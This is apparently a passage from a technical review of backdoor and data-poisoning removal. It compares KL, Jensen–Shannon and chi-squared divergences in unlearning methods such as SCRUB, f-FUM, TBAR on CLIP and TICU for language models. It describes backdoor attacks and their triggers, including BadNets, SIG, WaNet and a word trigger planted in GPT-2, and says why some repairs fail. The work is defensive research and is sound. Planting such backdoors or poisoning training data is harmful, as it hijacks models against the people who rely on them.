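| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.2 |

When the compromised model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the derivative with respect to any of the repaired model's scores is at most 1 in magnitude. However, the derivative for the target class is still close to that maximum after the repaired model has stopped predicting the class, so training keeps lowering that class's score long after the attack has stopped working.

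When the repaired model is the first argument of KL, the derivative approaches zero as that model becomes certain of the other class. Before then, the derivative can be arbitrarily large, depending on the compromised model's confidence. When the repaired model gives each class a probability of 0.5, raising the compromised model's probability for the target class from 0.99 to 0.999999 increases the KL derivative from 1.15 to 3.45. The same change increases the chi-squared derivative from 25 to about 250,000, but the JS derivative only from 0.134 to 0.137.

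The JS derivative is small throughout, peaks at about 0.15 when the target class has a probability of around 0.3, and then fades. Where the compromised model gives a class almost no probability, $p_k/m_k$ is close to 2. If the repaired model has moved all its probability to such classes, the logarithm and the KL term inside the bracket are both close to log 2 and cancel out. On the classes it has moved away from, $p_k$ is close to zero, so the derivative is too.

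This fading is a known problem in training image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to make images indistinguishable from real ones, originally by approximately minimising JS. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that generated and real images hardly overlap early in training, so JS is almost at its maximum and the generator learns little from it. The usual remedy replaces the generator's loss, which they prove amounts to minimising a different divergence. A method that maximises JS reaches this flat region at the end of training, where the weak gradient slows further changes to the model.

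Some evidence suggests that more divergence is not always better, which would make an objective that limits it useful. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), on removing training data from language models, tracked the KL divergence on the data to be forgotten, with the original model as the first argument. Results were best at moderate values and worse at very low values and at very high ones, such as those produced by plain gradient ascent on the loss. The paper suggests that maximising this KL explicitly may not be the right objective. This doesn't show that high KL caused the worse results, since the methods that reached high values also differed in other ways. But it is consistent with the derivative $p_k - q_k$, which keeps pushing the divergence up however large it already is.

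### What a bounded value guarantees

The largest value an f-divergence can take has two parts. A theorem that Novello and colleagues use gives the limit as

$$f(0) + \lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{f(u)}{u}$$

The first part is the contribution, per unit of probability, from classes to which the repaired model no longer gives any probability. The second is the corresponding contribution from classes to which only the repaired model gives probability.

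| Divergence | Dropped classes | Added classes |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$ | Infinite | Finite |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ | Finite | Infinite |
| Chi-squared | 1 | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log 2$ | $\tfrac12\log 2$ |
| Total variation | ½ | ½ |

The limit matters because the defender weighs the divergence against a retention term. In the two-class model above, with the compromised model first in KL, reducing the target class's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion adds about 13.7 to the KL divergence. The label changed long before that, so the defender gains nothing, but the increase could offset a large loss on a clean image in the objective. JS is already 0.64 when the target class has a probability of 0.01 and can rise only to 0.67, so reducing the probability further on one poisoned image can offset little additional loss elsewhere.

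Like JS, KL with the repaired model first has an upper limit when the compromised output is fixed. If the smallest probability in that output is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, about 20 times that of JS, so the two differ in degree.

Karimian and colleagues also use the limit in a convergence proof. With JS, their combined objective can never fall below $-\rho\log 2$, because the retention term is never negative. An objective with a lower bound cannot keep falling by a fixed amount at every step, so the gradient must eventually become small, apart from an error due to alternating between the two terms. For KL and chi-squared, they have to assume a lower bound. The proof covers an idealised version of the method with one full-batch step per phase. A small gradient is also little evidence that the backdoor has been repaired, because the compromised model itself has a gradient close to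 zero.

The weights can still change a great deal when the divergence is bounded, as Karimian and colleagues acknowledge. The gradient for a weight depends on the derivative with respect to each score, multiplied by the weight's effect on that score. If the weight multiplies an activation of 50, a JS derivative of 0.15 gives a gradient of 7.5. The step also depends on the learning rate, and many small steps can add up to a large change. With Adam, the steps may not shrink much as the gradient fades, because the optimiser divides by the gradient's recent size.

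Limiting the divergence on the forget set doesn't protect other inputs either. Karimian and colleagues illustrate this with two well-separated classes of points on a plane, plus some maliciously labelled points near the boundary. When they only raised the divergence on the malicious points, the boundary between the classes collapsed and the model misclassified clean points. Recovery was then more like retraining from scratch. When they alternated these steps with training on the retained points, the distortion stayed local, and a short final phase of training on the retained points removed it.

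### Symmetry and rare classes

Symmetry, which papers often list among the advantages of JS, makes no difference in this objective because one of the two distributions is frozen, so training never swaps them. It also makes no difference at the start of training, when the two distributions are close. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes that every f-divergence with $f''(1) > 0$ is symmetric for nearby distributions. In the example with a one-point change, KL is 0.0010 in one order and 0.0009 in the other.

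When two distributions are far apart, symmetry means that dropping a class and adding one count equally. This is somewhat useful, since a repair should both remove the airplane prediction and introduce the dog. But symmetry does not make a divergence safe to maximise. The sum of KL in both orders is also symmetric, yet it is infinite when a class is dropped or added. JS is more useful because it limits how much either kind of mismatch can contribute. Shannon and colleagues compare JS with half the KL sum and find that they weight large mismatches very differently.

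The divergences differ more clearly in how they treat low-probability classes. Suppose the compromised model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 to airplane, dog and truck, and the repaired model takes one percentage point from airplane. It can move that point to dog, which already had about 10%, or to truck, which had almost none. The table shows how much each choice raises the divergence.

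| Divergence | Point goes to "dog" | Point goes to "truck" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0011 | 1.00 | 899 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ | 0.00054 | 0.037 | 68 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00013 | 0.0033 | 25 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P)$ | 0.00053 | 0.0096 | 18 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Maximising chi-squared pushes training strongly towards whichever class the compromised model found least plausible, which need not be the correct one. Karimian and colleagues argue for chi-squared partly because it penalises large probability gaps, which can help with outliers and unbalanced classes. But those benefits come from work that minimises the divergence, and maximising it turns the penalty on large gaps into an incentive to create them.

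Maximising JS also favours rare classes, but less strongly, and the effect mostly disappears once the repaired model's probability for the target class reaches zero. Suppose the compromised model assigns probabilities of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to the target class, dog and truck, and the repaired model has reached (0, 0.5, 0.5). Maximising KL with the repaired model first still pushes up the score for truck, with a derivative of 0.21. For JS the derivative is only 0.009, so the rest of the objective almost entirely determines the choice between dog and truck.

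### Closed forms for image generators

Novello and colleagues derive similar results for diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it in many steps. At each step, the new model's output for the unwanted concept and the original model's output for the substitute are normal distributions with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so every f-divergence between them depends only on the squared distance $s$ between their means. Three of the formulas are

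$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{s}{2\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad H^2 = 1 - e^{-s/(8\sigma^2)} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = e^{s/\sigma^2} - 1$$

where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, an f-divergence that lies between 0 and 1. The KL formula is the mean squared error that earlier methods already used. At small distances, the three grow in proportion to 1, 1/4 and 2, which are again their values of $f''(1)$. Novello and colleagues leave out the constants, which makes the gradients equal near zero. The gradient of KL is then $\nabla s$, that of $H^2$ is $e^{-s}\,\nabla s$ and that of chi-squared is $e^{s}\,\nabla s$. For a single output value, this gives the following gradient sizes:

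| Distance between the means | $H^2$ | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 4.0 | 218 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 6.0 | 48,600 |

Only the squared Hellinger distance has a bounded gradient here, with a maximum of 0.86. In a classifier, however, the derivative of KL never exceeds 1 when the frozen model is the first argument, so whether a gradient is bounded depends on the kind of output as well as the divergence. The factor $e^{-s}$ applies to each example separately, so changing the learning rate for the whole batch cannot reproduce its effect.

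JS has no closed form in this setting, so Novello and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the two models' outputs apart. The estimates are rough with the small batches usual for these models. When they used JS to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an automatic classifier still recognised the style in 80% of the images. The figure was 20% with the closed form of $H^2$ and 10% with the closed form of chi-squared.

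The measured gradients followed the predicted order, and the small gradients protected other concepts. After 2,000 steps of erasing Salvador Dalí's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier recognised that style in 10% of images with $H^2$ and 7% with KL. It still recognised the cartoon dog Snoopy in every image with $H^2$, but in only 67% with KL. Small gradients can also weaken erasure. When the target was the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the classifier still recognised it in 70% of images with $H^2$ and 53% with KL.

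Larger gradients did not reliably lead to more complete erasure of a concept. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit nudity, the original model produced nudity in 66.9% of images. The rate fell to 6.3% with $H^2$, 12.0% with an earlier method based on KL, and 20.4% with chi-squared. On one set of prompts designed to bring the concept back, the KL method did best, at 6.3% compared with 15.7% for $H^2$.

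These experiments all minimise a divergence, so the outputs are furthest apart at the start. A loss whose gradient fades when outputs are far apart then provides little training signal for the examples with the most left to change. If a defender maximised $H^2$ instead, the same factor would shrink the gradient as the models separated, as it does for JS in a classifier. This follows from the formula, but Novello and colleagues did not test it.

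### The correct answer is missing from the objective

None of the derivatives above contains the true label $y$. For example, a triggered picture of a dog might have a compromised output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for the target class, "dog" and "truck", and a repaired output that has reached (0.80, 0.09, 0.11), with "truck" slightly ahead of "dog" by chance. The derivatives of KL with the compromised model first are −0.10, 0.04 and 0.06, so the truck score rises faster than the dog score and the accidental lead grows. The other divergences in the table of derivatives also favour "truck" here.

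Even when maximising JS divergence produces the right label, it can make the model more confident than a clean model would be. A model that had never seen the poisoned data might answer (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), which has a JS divergence of 0.52 from the compromised output. Complete certainty in "dog" has a higher divergence, 0.59, so maximising JS overshoots the clean model's answer. Karimian and colleagues call the lack of a known stopping point the missing-targets problem.

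Singh and colleagues report that in language models, methods that only move away from the original output tend to produce random tokens. An image classifier has fewer possible wrong outputs, but it also needs a separate training signal that favours the correct class. If the defender knows the true labels of the poisoned images, cross-entropy on those labels can provide this signal. Otherwise, as in SAU, it comes only from training on clean images.

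## Maximising divergence on examples known to be poisoned

SCRUB (Kurmanji et al., 2023) is the standard method for moving a repaired model away from the compromised one on examples known to be poisoned. It comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch.

### How SCRUB works

Write $d(x) = \mathrm{KL}(q(x) \parallel p(x))$, with the frozen compromised model's output first. With $N_r$ retained examples and $N_f$ examples in the forget set, SCRUB minimises

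$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{forget}} d(x)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable weights. Kurmanji and colleagues began with the last term alone. Performance on the forget set fell, as they intended, but so did performance on the retained data. They therefore added the first term, which keeps the two models' outputs close on retained examples, and then the cross-entropy on the correct labels.

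Minimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB instead alternates between one pass over the forget set, which raises the divergence, and one pass over the retained data, which lowers the other two terms. It finishes with several passes over the retained data to repair any remaining damage. Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen without harming performance on the retained data, usually after a few passes.

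Kurmanji and colleagues also wanted to use SCRUB to delete personal data. Pushing too far causes a different problem there, because an outsider can infer that someone asked for an example to be deleted if the model does unusually badly on it. To prevent this, they use a method called rewinding, which saves a copy of the model after every pass. At the end, they measure the model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, to see how well it does on such data without having trained on it. They then go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. In one CIFAR-10 test, an attacker could tell deleted examples from unseen ones with 78% accuracy without rewinding and 59% with it, compared with 54% for a retrained model.

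Rewinding to an earlier copy of the model is of little use for removing a backdoor, because the labels in the forget set are false and the defender wants the model never to predict them. The rule would probably not pick an earlier copy anyway, because the repair should change the model's predictions on held-out images with the trigger much as it changes them on the poisoned training images.

### Mislabelled data

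Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. In label confusion, some training examples from two classes have their labels swapped, and the model then mixes up the two classes on ordinary images. Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 training images each. They swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, trained a network on the result and put all 100 mislabelled images in the forget set. The table gives averages over three runs with a ResNet on the 200 test images of the two classes.

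| Model | Images misclassified | Images assigned to the other confused class |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.0% | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 52.0% | 79.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5% | 69.0 |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 19.7 |
| Retraining without the mislabelled images | 24.0% | 18.3 |

SCRUB did about as well as retraining here. On a second type of network, SCRUB reduced the error from 49.0% to 26.0%, while retraining reached 19.0%.

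The most informative comparison is with NegGrad+, which raises the ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set and lowers it on the retained data. SCRUB's forget term has almost the same effect as raising the cross-entropy. If the compromised model gives the false label a probability of 0.99, the derivatives of the KL divergence and the cross-entropy with respect to any score differ by at most 0.01. Using a divergence is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 19.0% and 47.5%. The alternating passes, the extra passes at the end and the term that limits changes to the retained outputs are more likely explanations, though this comparison cannot separate their effects.

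Success against label confusion may not carry over to backdoors. The retained data included 50 correctly labelled images of each confused class, so training on them directly counteracted the confusion, whereas clean images do not directly counteract a trigger. However, fine-tuning on the retained images alone barely reduced the confusion, so the forget set clearly contributed.

### The same scheme in federated learning

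In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own examples, and the server averages the resulting weights. One client with poisoned data can plant a backdoor in the shared model, and the others cannot inspect the poisoned images.

f-FUM, the method of Karimian and colleagues, carries SCRUB's two kinds of pass over to this setting. Clients with data to forget first raise a divergence from the compromised model on that data, and the server averages their weights, giving clients with more forgotten examples more influence. Clients with retained data then lower the KL divergence and the supervised loss on it, and the server averages again. On CIFAR-10, f-FUM repeats this pair of phases five times and then runs ten more phases on retained data only. That makes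 20 exchanges with the server, compared with 200 in the original training.

The client that holds the poisoned data has to take part in the forgetting phase. This is reasonable if the client discovers that someone tampered with its data, but a client that planted the backdoor on purpose has no reason to cooperate.

### How maximisation alone destroys the boundary

In Karimian and colleagues' toy problem, the boundary between the two classes collapsed when training only raised the divergence on the maliciously labelled points. A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose clean points of class A lie at $x = -2$ and those of class B at $x = 2$. An attacker adds a point at $x = 0.25$, which belongs to class B but is labelled A. The compromised model gives class B the score $4x - 4$ and predicts B when the score is positive, so its boundary is at $x = 1$ and it labels the poisoned point A.

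Once training has begun to move in the right direction, each gradient step on the poisoned point raises the slope of the score by a quarter as much as it raises the constant. When the constant has risen by a total of $\Delta$, the score is $-3 + 1.06\Delta$ at the poisoned point and $-12 + 0.5\Delta$ at the clean class A points. The model labels the poisoned point correctly once $\Delta$ exceeds 2.8, which is the natural place to stop. If training continues until $\Delta$ exceeds 24, the boundary passes $x = -2$ and the model labels every clean point B.

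With KL in SCRUB's order, little slows the boundary as it moves towards the clean points. When the model gives class B a probability of 0.99 at the poisoned point, the derivative of KL with respect to the score is still 0.94, while that of JS is about 0.02. JS would therefore almost stop moving the boundary long before it reached the clean points. With either divergence, a retention term protects the clean points. The cross-entropy on them has almost no gradient while they are far from the boundary, but as the boundary approaches, the gradient grows and opposes its movement.

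### Comparing the three divergences

Karimian and colleagues compared KL, JS and chi-squared on the forget set, with the repaired model as the first argument. They always used KL to measure divergence from the compromised model on retained data. For each setting they trained one compromised model, gave every method the same forget set and the same number of exchanges with the server, and repeated the repair three times. They reported results for the saved copy with the highest accuracy on clean validation images.

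In the client-removal tests, one client's data was partly corrupted, and the aim was to remove that client's whole contribution. With five clients, 66% of that client's images were corrupted, or about 13% of all training images. With ten clients, the figures were 80% and 8%. The backdoor used a 3×3-pixel trigger, and label confusion swapped the labels of paired classes. The table gives clean accuracy after repair.

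| Corruption and dataset | Clients | KL | JS | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69.62% | 77.50% | 77.22% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.84% | 72.74% | 72.92% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 39.55% | 55.93% | 48.48% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 73.10% | 75.13% | 73.82% |
| Label confusion, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.36% | 77.22% | 61.07% |
| Label confusion, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.24% | 72.90% | 77.43% |
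| Label confusion, Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 58.58% | 78.12% | 61.07% |
| Label confusion, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 77.62% | 77.87% | 77.43% |

The choice of divergence mattered much more with five clients than with ten. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor with five clients, JS and chi-squared beat KL by nearly eight percentage points. With ten clients, all three were within about one point, which is no more than the variation between runs. With fewer clients, the corrupted client holds a larger share of the data, so the forgetting phase has more to undo and can probably do more damage.

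The chi-squared averages for label confusion are identical to two decimal places on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with both five and ten clients, which suggests a copying error. Excluding these results, JS had the highest accuracy in most of the comparisons and was close to the highest in the rest.

JS was more consistently the best divergence when every client removed a small part of its data. With 2% removed, it had the highest accuracy of the three divergences in all ten combinations of dataset, corruption and number of clients. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor with ten clients, accuracy rose from 53.38% to 73.40% with JS, 68.62% with KL and 57.86% with chi-squared. A baseline that raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, within limits, and then fine-tunes the model reached 62.00%. On Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, the same baseline reached 79.53%, compared with 76.70% for JS.

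Only the CIFAR-100 tests report the ASR, and they cover KL and JS but not chi-squared. The next table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. NoT flips the sign of some of the model's weights and then fine-tunes the model.

| What is removed | Before repair | KL | JS | NoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five clients | 72.05% (47.90%) | 5.80% (50.10%) | 7.98% (50.22%) | 0.59% (44.40%) |
| One of ten clients | 77.24% (48.21%) | 2.16% (49.44%) | 1.04% (49.06%) | 0.38% (46.18%) |
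| 10% of the data of each of five clients | 81.07% (45.16%) | 0.34% (51.03%) | 0.68% (50.35%) | 34.30% (38.58%) |

KL had the lower ASR in two of these settings and JS in the other, with similar clean accuracy. JS therefore does not show the large advantage it had on CIFAR-10, and this is the only dataset where the results measure the backdoor directly.

NoT had the lowest ASR when removing a whole client, but its clean accuracy was 3 to 6 points below that of KL. Karimian and colleagues point out that a damaged model can have a low ASR because it rarely predicts the target class. On CIFAR-100, a model that guessed at random would have an ASR of about 1%. NoT was still far better than guessing, so it may have removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy in the process. Its results in the third row, however, are worse on both measures.

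### What these experiments cannot show

The comparison lacks a version of f-FUM that skips maximisation and only trains on retained data. Clean accuracy rose by 25 points in the five-client CIFAR-10 test with JS, but the model was also trained on clean data for 15 phases, which may account for some or all of the gain. On CIFAR-100, only 2 of the 30 phases raised the divergence. The baselines do not provide this check because they all damage the model in some way before fine-tuning it.

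The tests may not isolate the effect of the forget-side divergence. In a footnote, Karimian and colleagues describe the variants as (KL, D, D), where D is the divergence being tested. This suggests that a second part of the loss, possibly the supervised loss on retained data, changed along with the forget term. If so, the different supervised loss could partly account for the differences in clean accuracy.

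The reported variation between runs also covers only part of the uncertainty, because all three repairs in each setting started from the same backdoored model. Another backdoored model trained the same way might give a different ranking.

Client removal also puts the client's clean images in the forget set. With five clients, about a third of that set consists of clean images that the compromised model may classify correctly. Raising the divergence on them trains the repaired model away from correct answers. A divergence whose gradient fades would limit this damage, which could be one reason JS kept more accuracy than KL. A defender who has separated the poisoned images from the clean ones would not necessarily see this benefit.

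Tests with a single client, which is ordinary centralised training, give less support to JS. Karimian and colleagues allowed only two rounds of maximisation and minimisation, then one more pass over the retained data. They started from a CIFAR-10 model with a test error of 4%. Removing 500 examples of one class raised the error to 18.64% with KL and 21.68% with JS. Removing 500 examples from each of two classes raised it to 26.27% with KL and 34.23% with JS. KL had the lower error in four of the five scenarios with this model. Karimian and colleagues emphasise that JS usually varied less between runs, but lower variance is not an advantage when the error is consistently higher. The model was seriously damaged when it had little time to recover, despite the bounded divergence and the retention term.

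### Why knowing the poison may not be enough

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) presents the strongest challenge to this approach. It tests eight unlearning methods, including SCRUB, NegGrad+ and gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary loss on the forget set with no retention term. Each method received every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method removed every type of poisoning, and the methods that failed varied with the type.

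Three of the attacks had no trigger. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular test images chosen in advance. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all images. Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training images, with almost no effect on accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues then check whether the model's gradients still correlate with that noise. The fourth attack gave GPT-2, a small language model used here to classify film reviews, a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney".

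The results for indiscriminate poisoning on CIFAR-10 show most clearly what maximisation contributes. The table gives test accuracy after ten passes of unlearning.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent on retained data | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
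| Retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% |

In these figures, SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the larger attack, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning. Training on the retained data alone did better, so the maximisation step seems to have reduced accuracy here without any benefit. The 10% results are no better than guessing among ten classes. NegGrad+ collapsed despite its retention term, so such a term does not guarantee stability.

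How the attacks work helps explain the failures. In the image experiments, the attacker changes the pixels of the poisoned images but keeps their correct labels. The compromised model will therefore probably predict "dog" for a poisoned picture of a dog, and raising the divergence on that picture pushes the repaired model away from the right answer. The harmful behaviour appears on other images, outside the forget set.

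A model compromised by BadNets gives the attacker's answer on the images in the forget set, so raising the divergence there acts directly on the behaviour the defender wants to remove. SIG is also a backdoor attack, but it adds its wave pattern to images whose labels are correct. A defender facing SIG would do better to put the pattern on images of other classes and use those as the forget set.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two other explanations. Removing poisoned examples may require a larger change to the weights than removing ordinary ones, and so more training steps than the budget allows. The required change may also be nearly perpendicular to the gradients on clean data, in which case training on clean data cannot undo the poison. They tested both explanations on simple linear or logistic models and found support for them. The second explanation would favour using the poisoned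 examples in the updates, as SCRUB does. It fits the backdoor results better than the results in the table above, where clean data alone recovered most of the accuracy.

The paper offers limited evidence about divergence and backdoors because its image experiments contain no trigger and its results for the GPT-2 backdoor do not include SCRUB. The failures show that a forget set and a retention term are not enough for poisoning in general, but they do not show how well SCRUB removes a standard image backdoor.

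Later work has mostly supported the narrower conclusion that success depends on the attack. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, includes a CIFAR-10 test with 5,000 identified backdoor images and reports that results vary considerably with the type and setting of the poisoning. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, cites Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence that existing methods often leave poisoned behaviour in place.

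### Gradient ascent on backdoors in CLIP

Results on a larger model are more encouraging. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors from CLIP, which matches images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with class names. They planted the backdoors using 500,000 image–caption pairs and gave the defender 1,500 pairs with the true trigger.

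Gradient ascent on these pairs uses cross-entropy rather than a divergence, but its forget term is close to SCRUB's when the compromised model is confident in the attacker's answer. While the two models are still identical, the cross-entropy has a small gradient in the right direction, whereas the gradient of any smooth divergence is zero.

Abdelraheem and colleagues compared ascent with their own method, TBAR. TBAR first fine-tunes the compromised model further on triggered examples with the attacker's labels, which strengthens the backdoor. It then takes the change in the weights and subtracts a multiple of it from the compromised model:

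$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{comp}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{comp}})$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is chosen with validation data. This works if one direction in weight space controls the response to the trigger and has little effect on clean images.

The table gives the ASR for the smaller CLIP model, with clean accuracy in brackets. In the last two columns, the defender does not have the trigger and instead uses a pattern reconstructed from the model and clean images.

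| Attack | Before | Ascent, true trigger | TBAR, true trigger | Ascent, reconstructed | TBAR, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.48% (61.69%) | 7.95% (59.89%) | 0.38% (59.28%) | 8.30% (60.41%) | 0.33% (60.29%) |
| Blended | 99.67% (61.39%) | 0.01% (59.92%) | 0.09% (60.46%) | 76.40% (56.92%) | 0.90% (55.56%) |
| WaNet | 93.12% (61.32%) | 0.04% (58.71%) | 0.05% (60.14%) | 35.67% (60.22%) | 0.64% (56.85%) |

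With the true trigger, ascent reduced the ASR to almost zero for two attacks and lowered accuracy by less than three points in each case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs lowered accuracy by about ten points and left the ASR of BadNets at 13.72%. Knowing the trigger helped more than having far more clean data. With a reconstructed trigger, ascent became unreliable. TBAR kept working, although it lost four to six points of accuracy on Blended and WaNet. Neither method could use a reconstructed trigger against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, because the reconstruction method cannot detect it.

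The success of ascent depends on stopping in time. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes over the triggered examples could match TBAR, but further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy. They attribute TBAR's stability to the fixed direction in which it moves the weights.

Gradient size may be another part of the explanation. If the fine-tuning in TBAR consisted of a single gradient step, subtracting the change would be exactly one step of gradient ascent. With more steps, the methods differ because TBAR's fine-tuning lowers a loss that is already small, so its gradients tend to stay small, while ascent raises the loss, and its gradients grow as the model moves away from the attacker's answer. After TBAR's fine-tuning, the defender can also try different values of $\alpha$ without further training.

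Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that ascent works in CLIP because the backdoor and the ordinary abilities occupy largely separate directions in the weights, and cite earlier evidence that this separation increases with model size. This may explain why their results differ from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but the attacks also differ. All of these CLIP forget sets pair a visible or hidden trigger with the attacker's answer, the case that best suits maximisation. Testing the same attacks on small and large models would distinguish between the two explanations.

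Smaller networks are also sensitive to when training stops. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, applied gradient ascent to CIFAR-10 networks, with and without descent on retained data. Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it. Even with ten examples to forget, success depended on choosing the right learning rate and number of steps. The researchers expect SCRUB to face similar difficulties, but they did not include it in their main experiments.

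Their explanation is that the forget and retained sets are statistically related. If forget examples are picked at random from clean data, a model retrained without them should still classify most of them correctly, so raising their loss moves the model away from the retrained one. This argument does not apply directly to falsely labelled triggered images, because a retrained model would not predict the attacker's labels. However, a triggered picture of a dog is still mostly the same as a clean one, so an update that changes the model's output on it can also affect the output on clean pictures of dogs.

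### When the forget set is incomplete

All the results so far are for a defender who has found every poisoned example or knows the trigger. If the defender finds only some of the poisoned examples, SCRUB and f-FUM have an additional problem because the missed ones stay in the retained data. The retention phase then trains the repaired model to match the compromised model's output on triggered images and to predict the attacker's label, which restores the backdoor that the divergence-maximising phase weakened.

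Retraining has the same weakness. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. Most unlearning methods, which try to imitate retraining, also failed. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the forget set, removed a BadNets backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poisoned examples.

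*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts SSD for incomplete forget sets and reduces the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. SSD does not need to train on the retained data afterwards, so poisoned examples missing from the forget set cannot restore the backdoor. A defender who uses SCRUB with an incomplete forget set could get a similar benefit by replacing the retained training data with a small clean set from a trusted source, but the model might lose accuracy on anything that set does not represent.

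## Using a divergence to move outputs toward a trusted answer

A repair can lower the divergence between the model's output and one the defender has reason to trust, instead of raising its divergence from the compromised model's output. Unlike a method that only pushes outputs away, this determines which classes receive the probability removed from the target class.

### Why the destination matters

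Suppose the compromised model gives a triggered picture of a dog probabilities of 0.90 for airplane, 0.04 for dog and 0.06 for truck. Raising the cross-entropy for "airplane" widens truck's accidental lead over dog, just as raising a divergence does. If training changed the scores directly in small steps, dog would be at about 0.17 and truck at about 0.73 by the time airplane had fallen to 0.10, an example of the trigger shifting that Chapagain and colleagues describe.

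Suppose the defender trusts the output $c = (0.02, 0.96, 0.02)$ and lowers $\mathrm{KL}(c \parallel p)$, where $p$ is the output for the triggered picture. The derivative with respect to each score is $p_k - c_k$, which gives 0.88, −0.92 and 0.04, so gradient descent lowers the airplane score, raises the dog score and slightly lowers the truck score. Two full steps would take the output to (0.41, 0.47, 0.12), changing the label to "dog". Training stops changing the output when $p$ equals $c$, because the derivatives are then zero.

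The Jensen–Shannon divergence would initially change the airplane and dog scores at rates of only about 0.06. This weak gradient makes it safer to maximise, but is a drawback when moving outputs toward a trusted answer.

### The same input without the trigger

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), the method of Chapagain and colleagues, takes the trusted answer from the model itself. It inserts the trigger $t$ into a clean sentence $x$ and trains the model to treat both versions alike. The loss is

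$$-\log p_y(x) + \big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \parallel p(x^t)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(x^t) \parallel p(x))\big] + 0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{comp}}\|^2$$

Here $x^t$ is the sentence with the trigger and $h$ is the model's internal representation. The last term keeps the weights near those of the compromised model.

In the dog example, the symmetric KL term starts at 6.32. If the model's output for the triggered picture moves to "truck", the term is still 4.05, so training continues even though the attack has failed.

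The model learns from both outputs, so the loss can also fall if the clean output moves toward the attacker's answer. Only the cross-entropy on clean sentences counteracts this. Treating the clean output as a fixed target would prevent it, but Chapagain and colleagues do not test this.

The defender needs clean sentences and a good estimate of the trigger. In the experiments, a clustering method picks out suspected poisoned sentences from the training data, and TICU estimates the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those sentences. Chapagain and colleagues do not report how accurate this detection was, so it is unclear how much better TICU would do with the true trigger.

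The evaluation of TICU covers five language models, three text-classification datasets and three attacks, for a total of 45 combinations. The main measure is how close a repaired model's accuracy on triggered text comes to that of a model retrained on clean data. TICU came closer than the strongest competing method in 30 combinations, but it had the lower attack success rate (ASR) in only 17. One of its reported ASRs, 60.30%, must be a mistake, because the same model labelled 95.29% of the triggered posts correctly and the posts are split evenly between two classes.

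The two measures differ most for LLaMA-2 on film reviews, where the trigger is an unusual sentence structure. The competing method is negative preference optimisation, which is related to gradient ascent but more stable.

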